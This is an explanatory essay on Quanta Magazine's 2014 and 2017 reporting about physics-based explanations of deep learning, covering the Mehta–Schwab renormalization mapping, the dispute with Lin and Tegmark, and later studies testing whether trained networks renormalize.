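# Quanta Magazine's early reporting on physics-based explanations of deep learning, 2014 to 2017

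## What Quanta reported, and the ideas the reports rest on

On 4 December 2014 Quanta Magazine, an online magazine about mathematics and basic science, published an article by Natalie Wolchover on a possible explanation of deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple units, on examples such as photographs or speech recordings. It was breaking records in image and speech recognition, but nobody could fully explain why it worked. Wolchover reported that two physicists, Pankaj Mehta of Boston University and David Schwab of Northwestern University, had matched one form of deep learning to renormalization, a technique that replaces a physical system's small-scale details with a coarser description while keeping its large-scale behaviour. In September 2017 she reported on another explanation, a theory from the computer scientist Naftali Tishby.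 Between the two articles, Henry Lin and Max Tegmark offered a third explanation, that deep networks work because the physical world is simple.

### The December 2014 article

The article's headline is *A Common Logic to Seeing Cats and Cosmos*, but its web address contains the words "deep learning relies on renormalization, physicists find". The address implies that networks in general need renormalization to work. Wolchover does not go that far in the text, writing that "one form of deep learning works exactly like" the physicists' technique.

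In Wolchover's account, the idea began in 2010, when Schwab went to New York to hear a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist behind much of deep learning. Hinton trained his networks one layer at a time, which reminded Schwab of renormalization. Schwab phoned Mehta, and the two compared old papers by the physicist Leo Kadanoff with a pair of 2006 papers by Hinton and colleagues until they saw how to map the mathematics of one onto the other. They also trained a four-layer network on 20,000 samples from a standard model of a magnet, and found that units in higher layers came to represent larger and larger blocks of the magnet. Mehta called it "astounding" that this happened without anyone programming the blocks in.

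Ilya Nemenman, a biophysicist at Emory University, gave the strongest endorsement, crediting the pair with "exact proofs" of something "people only dreamed existed". He said that extracting relevant features in statistical physics and extracting them in deep learning "are one and the same". Tishby thought the paper "really opens up a door to something very exciting" and already had a larger idea, that renormalization and learning both compress information. "It's a bottleneck," he said. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist and neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said more cautiously that the work "might give us the tools" to make precise an old analogy between renormalization and perception. Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, who had devised an early learning rule with Hinton, connected the work to a conjecture about the brain: that some of its regions sit at a critical point,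 so that a change in any one neuron can affect all the others. Wolchover quoted no critic of the result.

Wolchover's article hedges its claims in several places. It says that a network looking at a cat photo "might use a different, more flexible form of renormalization", and the idea that such a network renormalizes at all was a conjecture. It says the brain "may" renormalize. Schwab thought it too soon to name a practical use, and Mehta called the finding "a hint". But near the top, Wolchover wrote without a hedge that renormalization enables networks to categorize data as, say, a cat, whatever its colour or posture. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) covers only unsupervised training, in which the network sees data without labels. Mehta and Schwab did not train a network to recognize cats, and their abstract concludes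 only that deep learning "may be employing" a scheme like renormalization.

Wired reprinted the article, and the technology forum Slashdot ran an excerpt. The physics review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) describes the paper itself as "very influential", though it also lists an earlier paper that connected renormalization with deep learning in a different way.

An editor's note at the foot of the article discloses that Mehta received funding from the Simons Foundation as a Simons Investigator. The foundation also funds the magazine. Simons Foundation's *New Quanta Magazine Website Launched* (2017) describes the magazine as editorially independent, and Quanta Magazine's *About Quanta*, its present statement of policy, adds that the foundation's grantees get no preferential treatment and that nobody outside the news team reviews articles before publication. The note could have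 added that the foundation also helped pay for the research the article covers. Boston University's Hariri Institute announced Mehta's award in 2014 as long-term research support, and Mehta and Schwab thank the Simons programme in their acknowledgments for partly supporting this work. Nothing suggests that the funding influenced the coverage.

### The 2017 article, and the paper Quanta passed over

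Wolchover (2017), in *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, presented Tishby's information bottleneck, the theory that a network learns by discarding whatever in its input does not help to predict the label. On the way she looked back at 2014, and her wording had narrowed. Hinton's algorithm now worked like renormalization "in a particular case", that of a magnet at its critical point, where the pattern of aligned regions looks alike at every scale. (Mehta and Schwab's samples in fact came from slightly above the critical temperature.)

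Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist at New York University, raised an objection missing from the first article. Cranmer said that the natural world does not repeat itself at every scale but consists of "eyeballs on faces on people on scenes", and so did not credit renormalization with the success of deep learning on natural images. The objection does not dispute the mathematics of the 2014 paper, only the extension from magnets to photographs. Wolchover's first article had presented that extension as conjecture, but the headline omitted that qualification.

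Quanta seems not to have covered Lin and Tegmark's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), although the paper appeared between the two articles. Lin and Tegmark first posted it on 29 August 2016 and last revised it in August 2017. Quanta's archive page *What's up in Machine learning* lists nothing between 6 April 2016 and 19 September 2017. The magazine's page for neural networks has the same gap, and its page for deep learning has a longer one, from July 2015 to August 2017. Wolchover's articles from the autumn of 2016 are about other subjects.

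The publicity came from MIT Technology Review, which ran *The Extraordinary Link Between Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that September and wrote that the answer to the puzzle "depends on the nature of the universe". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied almost at once, in *In What Sense Does Deep Learning Reflect the Laws of Physics?* (2016), that the paper's conclusion was more limited and less original than the article suggested. Quanta first covered this line of work on 31 January 2019, in *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*. That article describes a later paper by Tegmark and David Rolnick on how deeper networks can need fewer neurons. It doesn't mention Lin or the 2016 argument.

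### Layers and weights

A unit of a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often an S-shaped curve. Its output becomes an input to the next layer. Everything the network learns is in the weights, which programmers usually set using backpropagation. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) explains this method as repeated use of the chain rule from calculus: it measures the error of the final output, computes how that error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it.

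Mathematicians had long known that such networks can in principle reproduce any function. In *Big Data's Mathematical Mysteries*, a column for Quanta, the mathematician Daubechies (2015) pointed out that the theorems allow networks to be enormously large, whereas working networks of the time had between two and about two dozen layers. Something about the data, the training, or the arrangement in layers had to explain why these networks worked, and physicists had experience with systems in which a few large-scale quantities matter and most details do not.

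### The Ising model and Kadanoff's blocks

Their standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. It is a lattice of spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to align. The coupling J sets how strong the tendency is. For a chain of spins v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, the energy function, or Hamiltonian, is

H = −J (v₁v₂ + v₂v₃ + v₃v₄ + …)

Each aligned pair lowers the energy by J and each opposed pair raises it by J. With the temperature set to one, a configuration's probability is proportional to e^(−H), so configurations with lower energy are more likely. When J = 1, two coupled spins are about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to agree as to disagree. Strong coupling has the same effect as low temperature.

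On a two-dimensional square lattice, the model has a phase transition at a coupling of about 0.44. With a weaker coupling, the lattice has small aligned regions that cancel out, and with a stronger one, most spins across the lattice point the same way. At the transition, called the critical point, the lattice is self-similar, with aligned regions of every size and smaller ones inside larger ones. Cranmer could not find this self-similarity in photographs.

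In 1966 Kadanoff proposed describing such a lattice by blocks. His method groups the spins into two-by-two squares and replaces each square with one new spin that summarizes it, for instance by pointing the way most of the four point. The new lattice has a quarter as many spins and twice the spacing. The next step is to find the couplings between block spins that give the blocks the right statistics, and then to group the blocks into larger blocks. A round of renormalization thus turns one set of couplings into another. Physicists call quantities that grow in importance from round to round "relevant" and those that fade "irrelevant".

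The new lattice is rarely as simple as the old one. Block spins can interact at longer distances, or three or four at a time, and the number of couplings grows with every round, so physicists approximate. Mehta and Schwab used a family of approximations called Kadanoff's variational renormalization, in which adjustable parameters link the old spins to the new ones. This method came after the block spins of 1966, though Wolchover treats the two as the same in her 2014 article. The earliest paper that Mehta and Schwab cite for it dates from 1976.

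### One renormalization, worked out

No approximation is necessary in a one-dimensional chain, which Mehta and Schwab use as their first example. They remove every other spin, which is a simpler step than blocking.

Take three neighbouring spins a, s and b, and remove s. To remove a spin correctly means to add up the probabilities of its two states, so that a and b keep exactly the statistics they had before. If a and b agree, the two states of s contribute e^(2J) + e^(−2J). If they disagree, s cannot satisfy both, its energy is zero either way, and the sum is 2. The ratio of these sums shows how much more likely a and b are to agree than to disagree. A direct coupling J′ between a and b would produce the ratio e^(2J′). Setting the two ratios equal and simplifying gives

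tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as J grows. The surviving spins form an Ising chain again, with spacing two and coupling J′, and the same step applies to that chain. From J = 1 the sequence runs as follows.

| Rounds | Spacing between surviving spins | Coupling | Chance that neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
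| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |

Although the forces inside the magnet are unchanged, the coupling shrinks because the remaining spins are farther apart in the original chain, and each link between them is another chance for their alignment to be lost. Spins eight places apart agree only slightly more often than two tossed coins do. A stronger initial coupling takes longer to shrink. J = 3 falls only to 2.65 in the first round, but it too ends at zero. At large enough scales, every such chain at a temperature above zero behaves like a row of independent spins, so a one-dimensional magnet has no lasting overall magnetization. This large-scale result follows from repeatedly applying a rule about three neighbouring spins.

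Renormalization also works perfectly on the chain, which has no critical point at any finite coupling. This is relevant to Sejnowski's remark in the 2014 article that renormalization could matter to the brain only if the brain sits at a critical point. Critical points are special because structure survives every round of renormalization, so there is still something to describe at the end.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines and deep belief networks

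The network on the other side of Mehta and Schwab's comparison is also a collection of spins. A restricted Boltzmann machine has two layers. The visible units hold the data, one unit per pixel for a black-and-white image, and the hidden units are extra variables that the modeller adds. Every connection joins a visible unit to a hidden one, and the word "restricted" refers to the absence of connections within a layer. For visible units vᵢ and hidden units hⱼ, Mehta and Schwab write the energy as

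E = Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ cᵢvᵢ

The weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j is wᵢⱼ, while bⱼ and cᵢ bias single units towards one state. With these signs, a negative weight makes two units tend to agree. As in the Ising model, the probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−E). Physicists usually calculate a magnet's behaviour from known couplings, but training has to find the couplings from data on the behaviour.

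The pixels of an image are correlated, but the visible units that represent them have no direct links, so the correlations come from the hidden units. The arithmetic is the same as in the chain. If one hidden unit is connected to two visible ones with equal weights, summing over its two states gives the visible pair an effective coupling whose tanh is the square of the weight's tanh. A hidden unit connected to many pixels can correlate them all.

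Training adjusts the weights and biases until the machine, running on its own, generates visible configurations with the same frequencies as the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the mismatch. It is the average over the data of log(P/p), where P is the true probability of a configuration and p is the model's. For example, if the data consist of a single pixel that is on 90% of the time, a model that turns it on 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 (in natural logarithms), one that turns it on 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.04, and only a model that turns it on 90% of the time has a divergence of zero. The exact calculation is infeasible for a real image, since a grid of 40 by 40 pixels has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ configurations, so programmers use a shortcut called contrastive divergence. They let the hidden units respond to a real example, let the machine reconstruct the visible units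 from that response, and change each weight according to the difference between how its two units vary together in the example and how they do in the reconstruction.

A deep belief network is a stack of these machines. Once the first is trained, its hidden units' responses to the data become the visible data of a second machine, whose hidden units feed a third, and so on. Each layer finds regularities among those found by the layer below, and this resemblance to physics struck Schwab at Hinton's lecture. The resemblance is limited because Kadanoff's blocks are always fewer than the spins they replace, whereas a hidden layer may be larger than the visible one. Mehta and Schwab note that such expansions are common.

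Hinton introduced the stacking because backpropagation stalled in networks of about five layers or more, where some of the derivatives it depends on became tiny. Training the layers one pair at a time brought the weights close to good values, and backpropagation could then finish the training. According to Physics Today, the success of this method brought the term "deep learning" into use, but the method did not last. Within a few years, faster processors allowed programmers to train even larger networks by backpropagation alone, without Boltzmann machines.

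## How renormalization was matched to a deep network, and whether trained networks renormalize

Kadanoff's variational method and a restricted Boltzmann machine both add a second set of spins to an existing one. In the physics method, the existing spins v belong to a magnet, and the added spins h should summarize them. In the network, v stands for the pixels of the data and h for the hidden units. Mehta and Schwab found a substitution that turns one set of equations into the other. The substitution takes only a few lines, and most of the later argument is about questions it doesn't settle.

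### The mapping

Kadanoff linked the two sets of spins with a function T(v,h), whose adjustable parameters set how strongly each coarse spin depends on each original one. Summing over the original spins leaves a Hamiltonian for the coarse spins alone:

e^(−H_RG(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

Here H is the magnet's own Hamiltonian, and Σᵥ means a sum over every configuration of v. Physicists then adjust T until the coarse spins have nearly the same free energy as the original ones. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H) over all configurations, and quantities such as the magnetization follow from how it changes with, for example, an external field. The method is exact when T meets the trace condition:

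Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1, for every configuration v

If this holds, adding the coarse spins and then summing over them again leaves the distribution of the original spins as it was.

A Boltzmann machine gives each joint configuration of v and h a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)). Mehta and Schwab set

T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v)

where H is now the Hamiltonian of the data, the negative logarithm of the data's true probabilities. In Kadanoff's formula, H(v) cancels and the right-hand side becomes the sum of e^(−E) over v. But that sum is also the network's probability for the hidden configuration h, apart from normalization. The hidden units therefore follow the renormalized Hamiltonian.

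The same substitution turns the trace condition into

Σₕ e^(−E(v,h)) = e^(−H(v))

The left side is the network's probability for the image v and the right side is its true probability, again apart from normalization. So the trace condition means the network reproduces the data distribution exactly, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of zero. In that case e^T is the probability of h given v, which a deep belief network uses to pass data up to its next layer.

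For the one-dimensional chain, the two physicists built a network by hand, without needing to train it. Its weights are the couplings from successive rounds of renormalization, so summing over a layer removes every other spin. They acknowledge as a shortcoming that half of the visible spins have no connection to the hidden layer, which therefore holds no information about them.

### What "exact" covers

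The two Hamiltonians are equal for any energy function E, because T is defined to make them equal. This generality weakens the equality as evidence about learning, since a network with random weights satisfies it as well as a trained one does. Only the trace condition distinguishes the two networks, and it concerns only how well a network reproduces its data. Mehta and Schwab present the generality as a strength, writing that the correspondence "holds for any Boltzmann Machine".

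The trace condition does not require the hidden units to summarize anything, either. Lin and Tegmark pointed out in September 2016 that any two systems that do not interact satisfy it, so one could call a cat a renormalized dog. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) makes the point formally by multiplying the distribution of the visible spins by that of the hidden spins. The product obeys the equations that Mehta and Schwab used to identify the two methods, yet its hidden spins are unrelated to its visible ones. For example, suppose a layer has ten hidden units, each on or off with equal probability, independently of the image and of each other. Each of their 1,024 configurations has e^T = 1/1,024, so the sum is 1 and the condition is met, but the layer contains no information about the image.

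A restricted Boltzmann machine cannot do this when its pixels are correlated, because its hidden units must carry the correlations. But they can do so without summarizing neighbouring pixels. Mehta and Schwab note that matching an arbitrary distribution over N pixels exactly can take 2^N hidden units, which is the opposite of coarse-graining. So the algebra is compatible with renormalization but does not imply that a trained network performs it.

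When no exact solution is available, physicists using Kadanoff's method minimize the difference in free energy, while programmers minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Mehta and Schwab say these are distinct approximation schemes. Since networks trained on real data are never exact, the mapping does not guarantee that a good network is also a good renormalization.

### The experiment on a two-dimensional magnet

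In their 2014 paper, Mehta and Schwab ran an experiment to see what a trained network does. They simulated a 40-by-40 Ising lattice at a coupling of J = 0.408, slightly weaker than the critical coupling, and trained a deep belief network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on the samples. The number of samples is 20,000 in the main text but 40,000 in the appendix. They trained the network by contrastive divergence with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of each weight and pushes most weights to zero. To find which lattice sites a unit in a higher layer depends on, they multiplied the weight matrices beneath it.

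Each unit turned out to depend on a compact patch of the lattice. The patches were about the same size within a layer and larger in higher layers, as with Kadanoff's blocks. The network could also use the 25 units of its top layer to rebuild the broad pattern of the three sample lattices shown in the paper.

The L1 penalty accounts for part of this. Mehta and Schwab chose its strength to prevent units from connecting to everything, so sparse connections were built in. The real finding is that the connections were also local, since nothing in the program specified which spins were neighbours. But this has a simpler explanation than renormalization. In a magnet near this temperature, nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a unit limited to a few connections works best when they go to neighbours.

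The paper does not report the couplings among the hidden units of each layer, which one would have to compare with those that renormalization predicts. It also reports no critical exponents (the numbers that describe how a magnet behaves near its critical point), no results at a second temperature, and no run without the penalty. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018), Iso, Shiba and Yokoo likewise objected that nobody had shown that the learned weights generate a renormalization flow.

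The word "exact" in the paper's title refers to the equations. Quanta applied it to the network's behaviour when it wrote "works exactly like". Mehta and Schwab had suggested only a "generalized RG-like scheme" (RG stands for renormalization group) for that behaviour, and their evidence was a picture of growing patches.

### The 2016 dispute

Lin and Tegmark were the mapping's first prominent critics, and they offered a counterexample in 2016. According to Equation 8 of the 2014 paper, the free energies match if and only if the trace condition holds. A network with the right free energy would then have to reproduce its data, but the counterexample shows that it need not.

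An example with one spin shows why. Suppose the data spin is up half the time. Both states then have H = 0, and the sum of e^(−H) is 2. Now suppose a model has this spin up 90% of the time, along with an independent hidden spin, and its joint weights are scaled to sum to 2. The free energy is the same, but the model's data spin is up too often.

Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied on 12 September that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. The counterexample violates the trace condition, which requires the sum of e^T over the hidden spin to be 1 for each value of the data spin. In the single-spin version, the sum is 1.8 when the data spin is up and 0.2 when it is down. These sums average to 1 over the data, which is all that equal free energies require. Schwab and Mehta wrote that the "if and only if" in equation 8 was a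 typo, since the trace condition implies equal free energies but not the reverse. They added that Kadanoff and his collaborators had known in 1976 that a good free energy does not guarantee good values for the quantities derived from it.

That settled the counterexample in favour of Schwab and Mehta, but Lin and Tegmark had a broader objection, which they developed in a revision later that month. Physicists who renormalize have already decided which features matter, usually large-scale ones. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, they need its temperature and can ignore the positions of its molecules. A network trained on unlabelled data has no labels to indicate which features matter. Lin and Tegmark concluded that renormalization is a special case of supervised learning, in which the labels define what matters. They acknowledged that the multi-scale entanglement renormalization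 ansatz, a method from quantum physics, produces a renormalization flow without supervision, but only because of the special structure of its network.

They also worked out an example of renormalization helping a classifier. It uses artificial images, which are random patterns whose statistics depend on a series of parameters. Replacing each two-by-two block of pixels with a suitably scaled average multiplies the first parameter by 4, leaves the second unchanged, and divides the third by 4 and the fourth by 16. After a few rounds, only the first two parameters matter. If the classes differ in those parameters, a network can discard the fine detail and still tell the classes apart.

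The version published in 2017 omits the appendix about the dispute. It still describes renormalization as a type of supervised learning, but concedes that what to call renormalization is "ultimately a matter of semantics". It leaves open whether ideas such as fixed points, the couplings that a round of renormalization leaves unchanged, can give concrete insight into learning algorithms. This is a considerable retreat from a claimed refutation. The point about relevance still holds, however, because the label of a photograph may depend on a small detail that renormalization would average away.

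### Training a network to renormalize

One way to meet that objection is to specify what the network should keep. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, took a small block of a lattice and chose its hidden spins to have as much mutual information as possible with the block's surroundings. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Details of the block that carry no information about the rest of the lattice therefore drop out. The method still uses restricted Boltzmann machines, but only to estimate the probabilities the calculation needs.

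Koch-Janusz and Ringel applied the algorithm to one- and two-dimensional models, where it reproduced the renormalization flow and gave the critical exponent of the Ising model. The 2014 experiment lacked this kind of quantitative check. A follow-up, *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), calculates the same information exactly for a hidden spin attached to part of a one-dimensional chain.

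So a neural network can learn to renormalize, but this one was trained with a different objective from that of Hinton's networks. A machine trained to reproduce its data does better by capturing any correlation, including the short-range ones that renormalization discards.

### The flow towards the critical temperature

Iso and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines with the ordinary objective on 10-by-10 Ising lattices, using 1,000 samples at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They gave a trained machine a fresh lattice, let it reconstruct the lattice through its hidden units, fed the reconstruction back in, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. To estimate the temperature of the reconstructions, they used a second network trained on lattices labelled with their temperatures.

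Renormalization drives a magnet away from its critical temperature, 2.27 in these units, but the machine drove lattices toward it. Whether the lattices started at temperature 0 or 6, their measured temperature moved to about 2.27 and stayed there, even when Iso and colleagues left the temperatures nearest the critical one out of the training data. This happened only in machines that had no more hidden units than their 100 visible units. With 225 hidden units, the measured temperature passed 2.27 and kept rising. Iso and colleagues conjectured that critical lattices attract the flow because they contain clusters of every size, and so combine the features of lattices at all other temperatures.

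*Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models* (Veiga and Vicente, 2020) examined the thermometer and cast doubt on whether the result was a discovery about learning. Veiga and Vicente reproduced the flow, then trained machines on data that gave no way to work out the critical temperature. One set came from the mean-field approximation, which ignores which spins are neighbours and puts the transition at 4. Another contained only perfectly ordered and perfectly random lattices. The thermometer readings still went to 2.27, even when new random weights were drawn at every step from a distribution fitted to those of a trained machine.

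| Training data or weights | Tested by | Final temperature reading |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures 0 to 6, up to 100 hidden units | Iso and colleagues | About 2.27 |
| Temperatures 0 to 6, 225 hidden units | Iso and colleagues | Passes 2.27 and keeps rising |
| Temperatures 4 to 6 only | Iso and colleagues | Passes 2.27 and keeps rising |
| Temperature 0 only | Iso and colleagues | Falls towards 0 |
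| Mean-field lattices | Veiga and Vicente | About 2.27 |
| Fully ordered and fully random lattices only | Veiga and Vicente | About 2.27 |
| New random weights at every step | Veiga and Vicente | About 2.27 |

The flow ends near 2.27 because the thermometer gives a reading close to that for lattices with a wide range of magnetizations. Any process that adds some disorder to ordered lattices and some order to random ones produces lattices in that range. Veiga and Vicente call the flow "artifactual" because the information about the critical temperature was in the thermometer, not the machine.

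De Mello Koch and colleagues relied less on the thermometer. They used it to select lattices from the flow, then measured directly how correlations in those lattices fade with distance. The correlation between single spins, which fades slowly and so reflects large scales, matched the theory of the critical magnet. A second correlation, between products of neighbouring spins, fades much faster and did not match. Ordinary simulations of the same size gave nearly the right answer for both, so the lattice was large enough for the test. The machine's output thus resembled a critical magnet at large scales but not at small ones.

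### Comparing layers with rounds of renormalization

De Mello Koch and colleagues also tested the 2014 proposal that each layer of a deep network performs one round of renormalization. Repeatedly reconstructing a lattice does not test this, because it never reduces the number of spins. The team trained a stack with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units on 30,000 lattices of 32 by 32 spins near the critical temperature, and also applied two rounds of block averaging to the lattices. They then compared how each hidden unit and each block spin was correlated with the original spins.

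Both methods gave local patches of high correlation, and the correlations within the patches fell off with distance in a similar way. This measurement supports the picture from 2014, and these authors do not mention a penalty on the weights. The match was imperfect because the network's correlations had an offset that the authors could not explain, and on a larger lattice some hidden units had several patches where a block spin has one.

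The temperatures differed more clearly. Above the critical point, each round of renormalization should roughly double the temperature, because the coupling between ever more distant spins weakens. Three rounds of block averaging on 64-by-64 lattices gave about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. (The starting temperature is 2.7 in the text but the critical value in the figure caption.) In a network of matching size, the temperature jumped to a high value after the first layer and stayed there for inputs at 2 and 2.269. For inputs at 2.7, the third layer was cooler than the second. The network thus failed the most direct test of the 2014 proposal among these studies. De Mello Koch and colleagues considered the overall similarities encouraging, but wrote that the temperature result "questions the identification of layers" with steps of renormalization.

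Later comparisons have moved away from Boltzmann machines. In *Towards quantifying information flows*, Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) computed how the Kullback-Leibler divergence changed as they removed spins from Ising models and as depth increased in a feedforward network. They report "qualitatively identical behavior". But similar curves are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since many processes that alter a distribution step by step could produce them.

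Gong and Xia (2026) make the strongest recent claim in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*. They proved that when a fully connected network reaches its optimal weights, the parameters describing its feature layer's output equal the fixed points that renormalization gives for the input data. The proof extends their earlier result for the one-dimensional Ising model to a class of continuous distributions. It goes further than the 2014 algebra because it concerns trained weights, but it establishes only where the network ends up. For example, renormalization of a one-dimensional chain with a finite coupling ends at J = 0, and many different routes could lead there. The theorem also assumes optimal training and data of a particular form, and Gong and Xia describe it as preparation for applying their framework to real-world data.

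### Renormalization in network theory now

Some physicists now use networks to do renormalization, without claiming that networks in general work this way. Zhao, Fogler and You (2025), in *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, built a network called RGFlow that learns from samples how to coarse-grain a system, without being given the underlying model. On a simple one-dimensional model, it found the textbook rule of removing spins. On a two-dimensional field theory, it located a critical point and estimated one of its exponents. Unlike Kadanoff's blocking, RGFlow's transformation can be reversed, because it separates the coarse variables from the details and keeps all the information.

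Theorists of deep learning use renormalization in another way. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida with contributions from Boris Hanin, starts from a network with random weights and calculates how the distribution of its signals changes from layer to layer. The book calls this "representation group flow", which has the same initials as renormalization group flow. It also has a critical point: unless the typical size of the initial weights is right, signals grow or die away as they pass through a deep network. This gives practical guidance for setting up a network before training.

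*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) treats the outputs of trained networks as a field, like those of particle physics, whose fluctuations come from the randomness of training. It is about scaling laws, the regular way a network's error falls as the network or its training data grow, and links them to fixed points of renormalization. In an ordinary field theory, each quantity has a scaling dimension, a number that describes how it changes with scale, but the usual definition does not work for these networks.

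In both newer theories, the theorist renormalizes a statistical description of many possible networks. Neither theory makes the claim Quanta reported in 2014, that the network itself renormalizes its data, with each layer summarizing the one below. Such a theory can predict how errors shrink with more data even if no layer of any network acts like a block of spins.

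## Lin and Tegmark's argument that networks work because physics is simple

Lin and Tegmark looked for an explanation in the data that networks learn from. For a greyscale image with a million pixels, each with 256 possible values, there are 256 to the power of a million possible images, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A program that separates cats from dogs must give each image a probability of showing a cat. An arbitrary rule for doing this would need a list with one entry per image, which is far more entries than the universe has atoms (about 10⁷⁸). Yet networks with thousands or millions of parameters classify such images well.

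They answer that the rules people want networks to learn are far from arbitrary, because physical processes generate the data. They argue that this lets a network work with few parameters and makes many layers more efficient than one. David Rolnick joined them as a co-author on the version published in 2017.

### Why few parameters are enough

To classify an image, a network has to compute the probability of each label given the image. Bayes' theorem gives this in terms of the reverse probability, such as the probability that a cat would produce that particular image. The negative logarithm of the reverse probability is a Hamiltonian, as it is for a magnet. If a network can compute one Hamiltonian per label, a standard final layer can convert them into the label probabilities, so classifying the image is only as hard as computing the Hamiltonians.

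In physics this is usually easy. The Ising Hamiltonian adds up products of two spins, so it is a polynomial of degree 2, and Lin and Tegmark note that physical Hamiltonians typically have degrees from 2 to 4. One reason is that, under renormalization, terms of higher degree tend to fade at large scales. But low degree is not enough, because a general polynomial of degree 4 in a million variables has about 4 × 10²² coefficients. Locality removes most of them, because things directly affect only their neighbours, and symmetry makes many of the rest equal. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 moments. A general Hamiltonian of degree 2 for the recording has 501,501 coefficients. If only successive moments interact, a few thousand remain, and if the same rule also holds at every moment, there are only three.

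A network that can add and multiply can compute any polynomial, and four hidden neurons are enough to multiply two numbers u and v. Let s be the smooth function that each neuron applies to its input. Then

uv ≈ [s(u+v) + s(−u−v) − s(u−v) − s(−u+v)] / (4s″(0))

where s″(0), the second derivative of s at zero, must not be zero. For small x, s(x) + s(−x) is roughly a constant plus s″(0)x². The constants cancel, which leaves s″(0) times (u+v)² − (u−v)², or 4uv. If s is the exponential function, u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the formula gives 0.02017, while the true product is 0.02. Dividing both inputs by ten and multiplying the output by a hundred improves this to 0.0200017. More rescaling makes the error as small as one likes, at the price of very large weights. A network of fixed size can therefore approximate a given polynomial to any accuracy, whereas the older theorems allowed the network to grow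 without limit as the error shrank.

The argument is less secure for photographs than for physics. Lin and Tegmark concede that discarding some variables of a simple system, or observing only some function of them, usually gives a complicated result. A photograph of a cat does both, since it records the light that reached the lens and leaves out nearly everything else about the cat.

### Why layers help

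A complicated distribution may be produced by a chain of simple steps. In the paper's cosmological example, about ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of density fluctuations in the early universe. These fluctuations shape the microwave background, our galaxy adds radio noise, and a satellite turns the result into about 10¹² measurements. In a simplified example with photographs, the label "cat or dog" determines the animal's shape, colour and posture, ray tracing turns these into an image, and later steps move the image, rescale it and add a background.

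A classifier has to run the chain backwards. Lin and Tegmark proved that it can do so one step at a time without losing any of the information the data still contain about the label. Their proof uses minimal sufficient statistics, which are the most compressed summaries that keep all the information in the data about a given stage. One can compute the summary for each stage from the summary for the stage after it. The classifier is therefore a composition of functions, one per step, and a deep network can use a few layers for each.

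The theorem guarantees that these functions exist, but not that a small network can compute them. Cosmologists have found efficient functions for their chain. A cipher is also a chain of simple steps, but nobody can recover the message in a reasonable time without the key.

Even if each step takes few neurons to undo, doing the whole job in a shallow network can take far more. Lin and Tegmark proved this for flattening, which means replacing a deep network with a shallower one that computes nearly the same function. A deep network can multiply n numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, using n − 1 of the four-neuron multipliers. A single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons, one for each way of putting plus and minus signs in front of the n numbers.

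| Numbers to multiply | Neurons in one hidden layer | Neurons in a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 256 | 28 |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 124 |

The paper rounds the deep count up to 4n, which is 128 for 32 numbers, but it prints 160 by mistake. The theorem applies only to numbers that vary continuously. If every input is 0 or 1, a single neuron can multiply any number of them, because the product is 1 only when the sum equals the number of inputs.

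### Whether the two parts fit together

Depth saves few neurons on the low-degree polynomials that, in Lin and Tegmark's argument, let networks learn with few parameters. Setting n = 4 in their formulas gives 2⁴ = 16 neurons for one layer and 4 × 4 = 16 for a deep network. They do not make this comparison themselves, but a later theorem strengthens it. In *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) calculated how many neurons a single hidden layer needs to compute any product of powers. By their formula, a product of degree 4 never needs more than 16. A local Hamiltonian has relatively few terms, so one layer can compute it with at most 16 neurons per term, which leaves little room for a deeper network to use fewer.

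Depth can still reduce the number of connections needed to compute low-degree polynomials. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is a polynomial of degree 1. Computing it in layers takes about n log n connections instead of n², which is tens of thousands of times fewer for a million inputs. This saving is still much smaller than the exponential one in the table.

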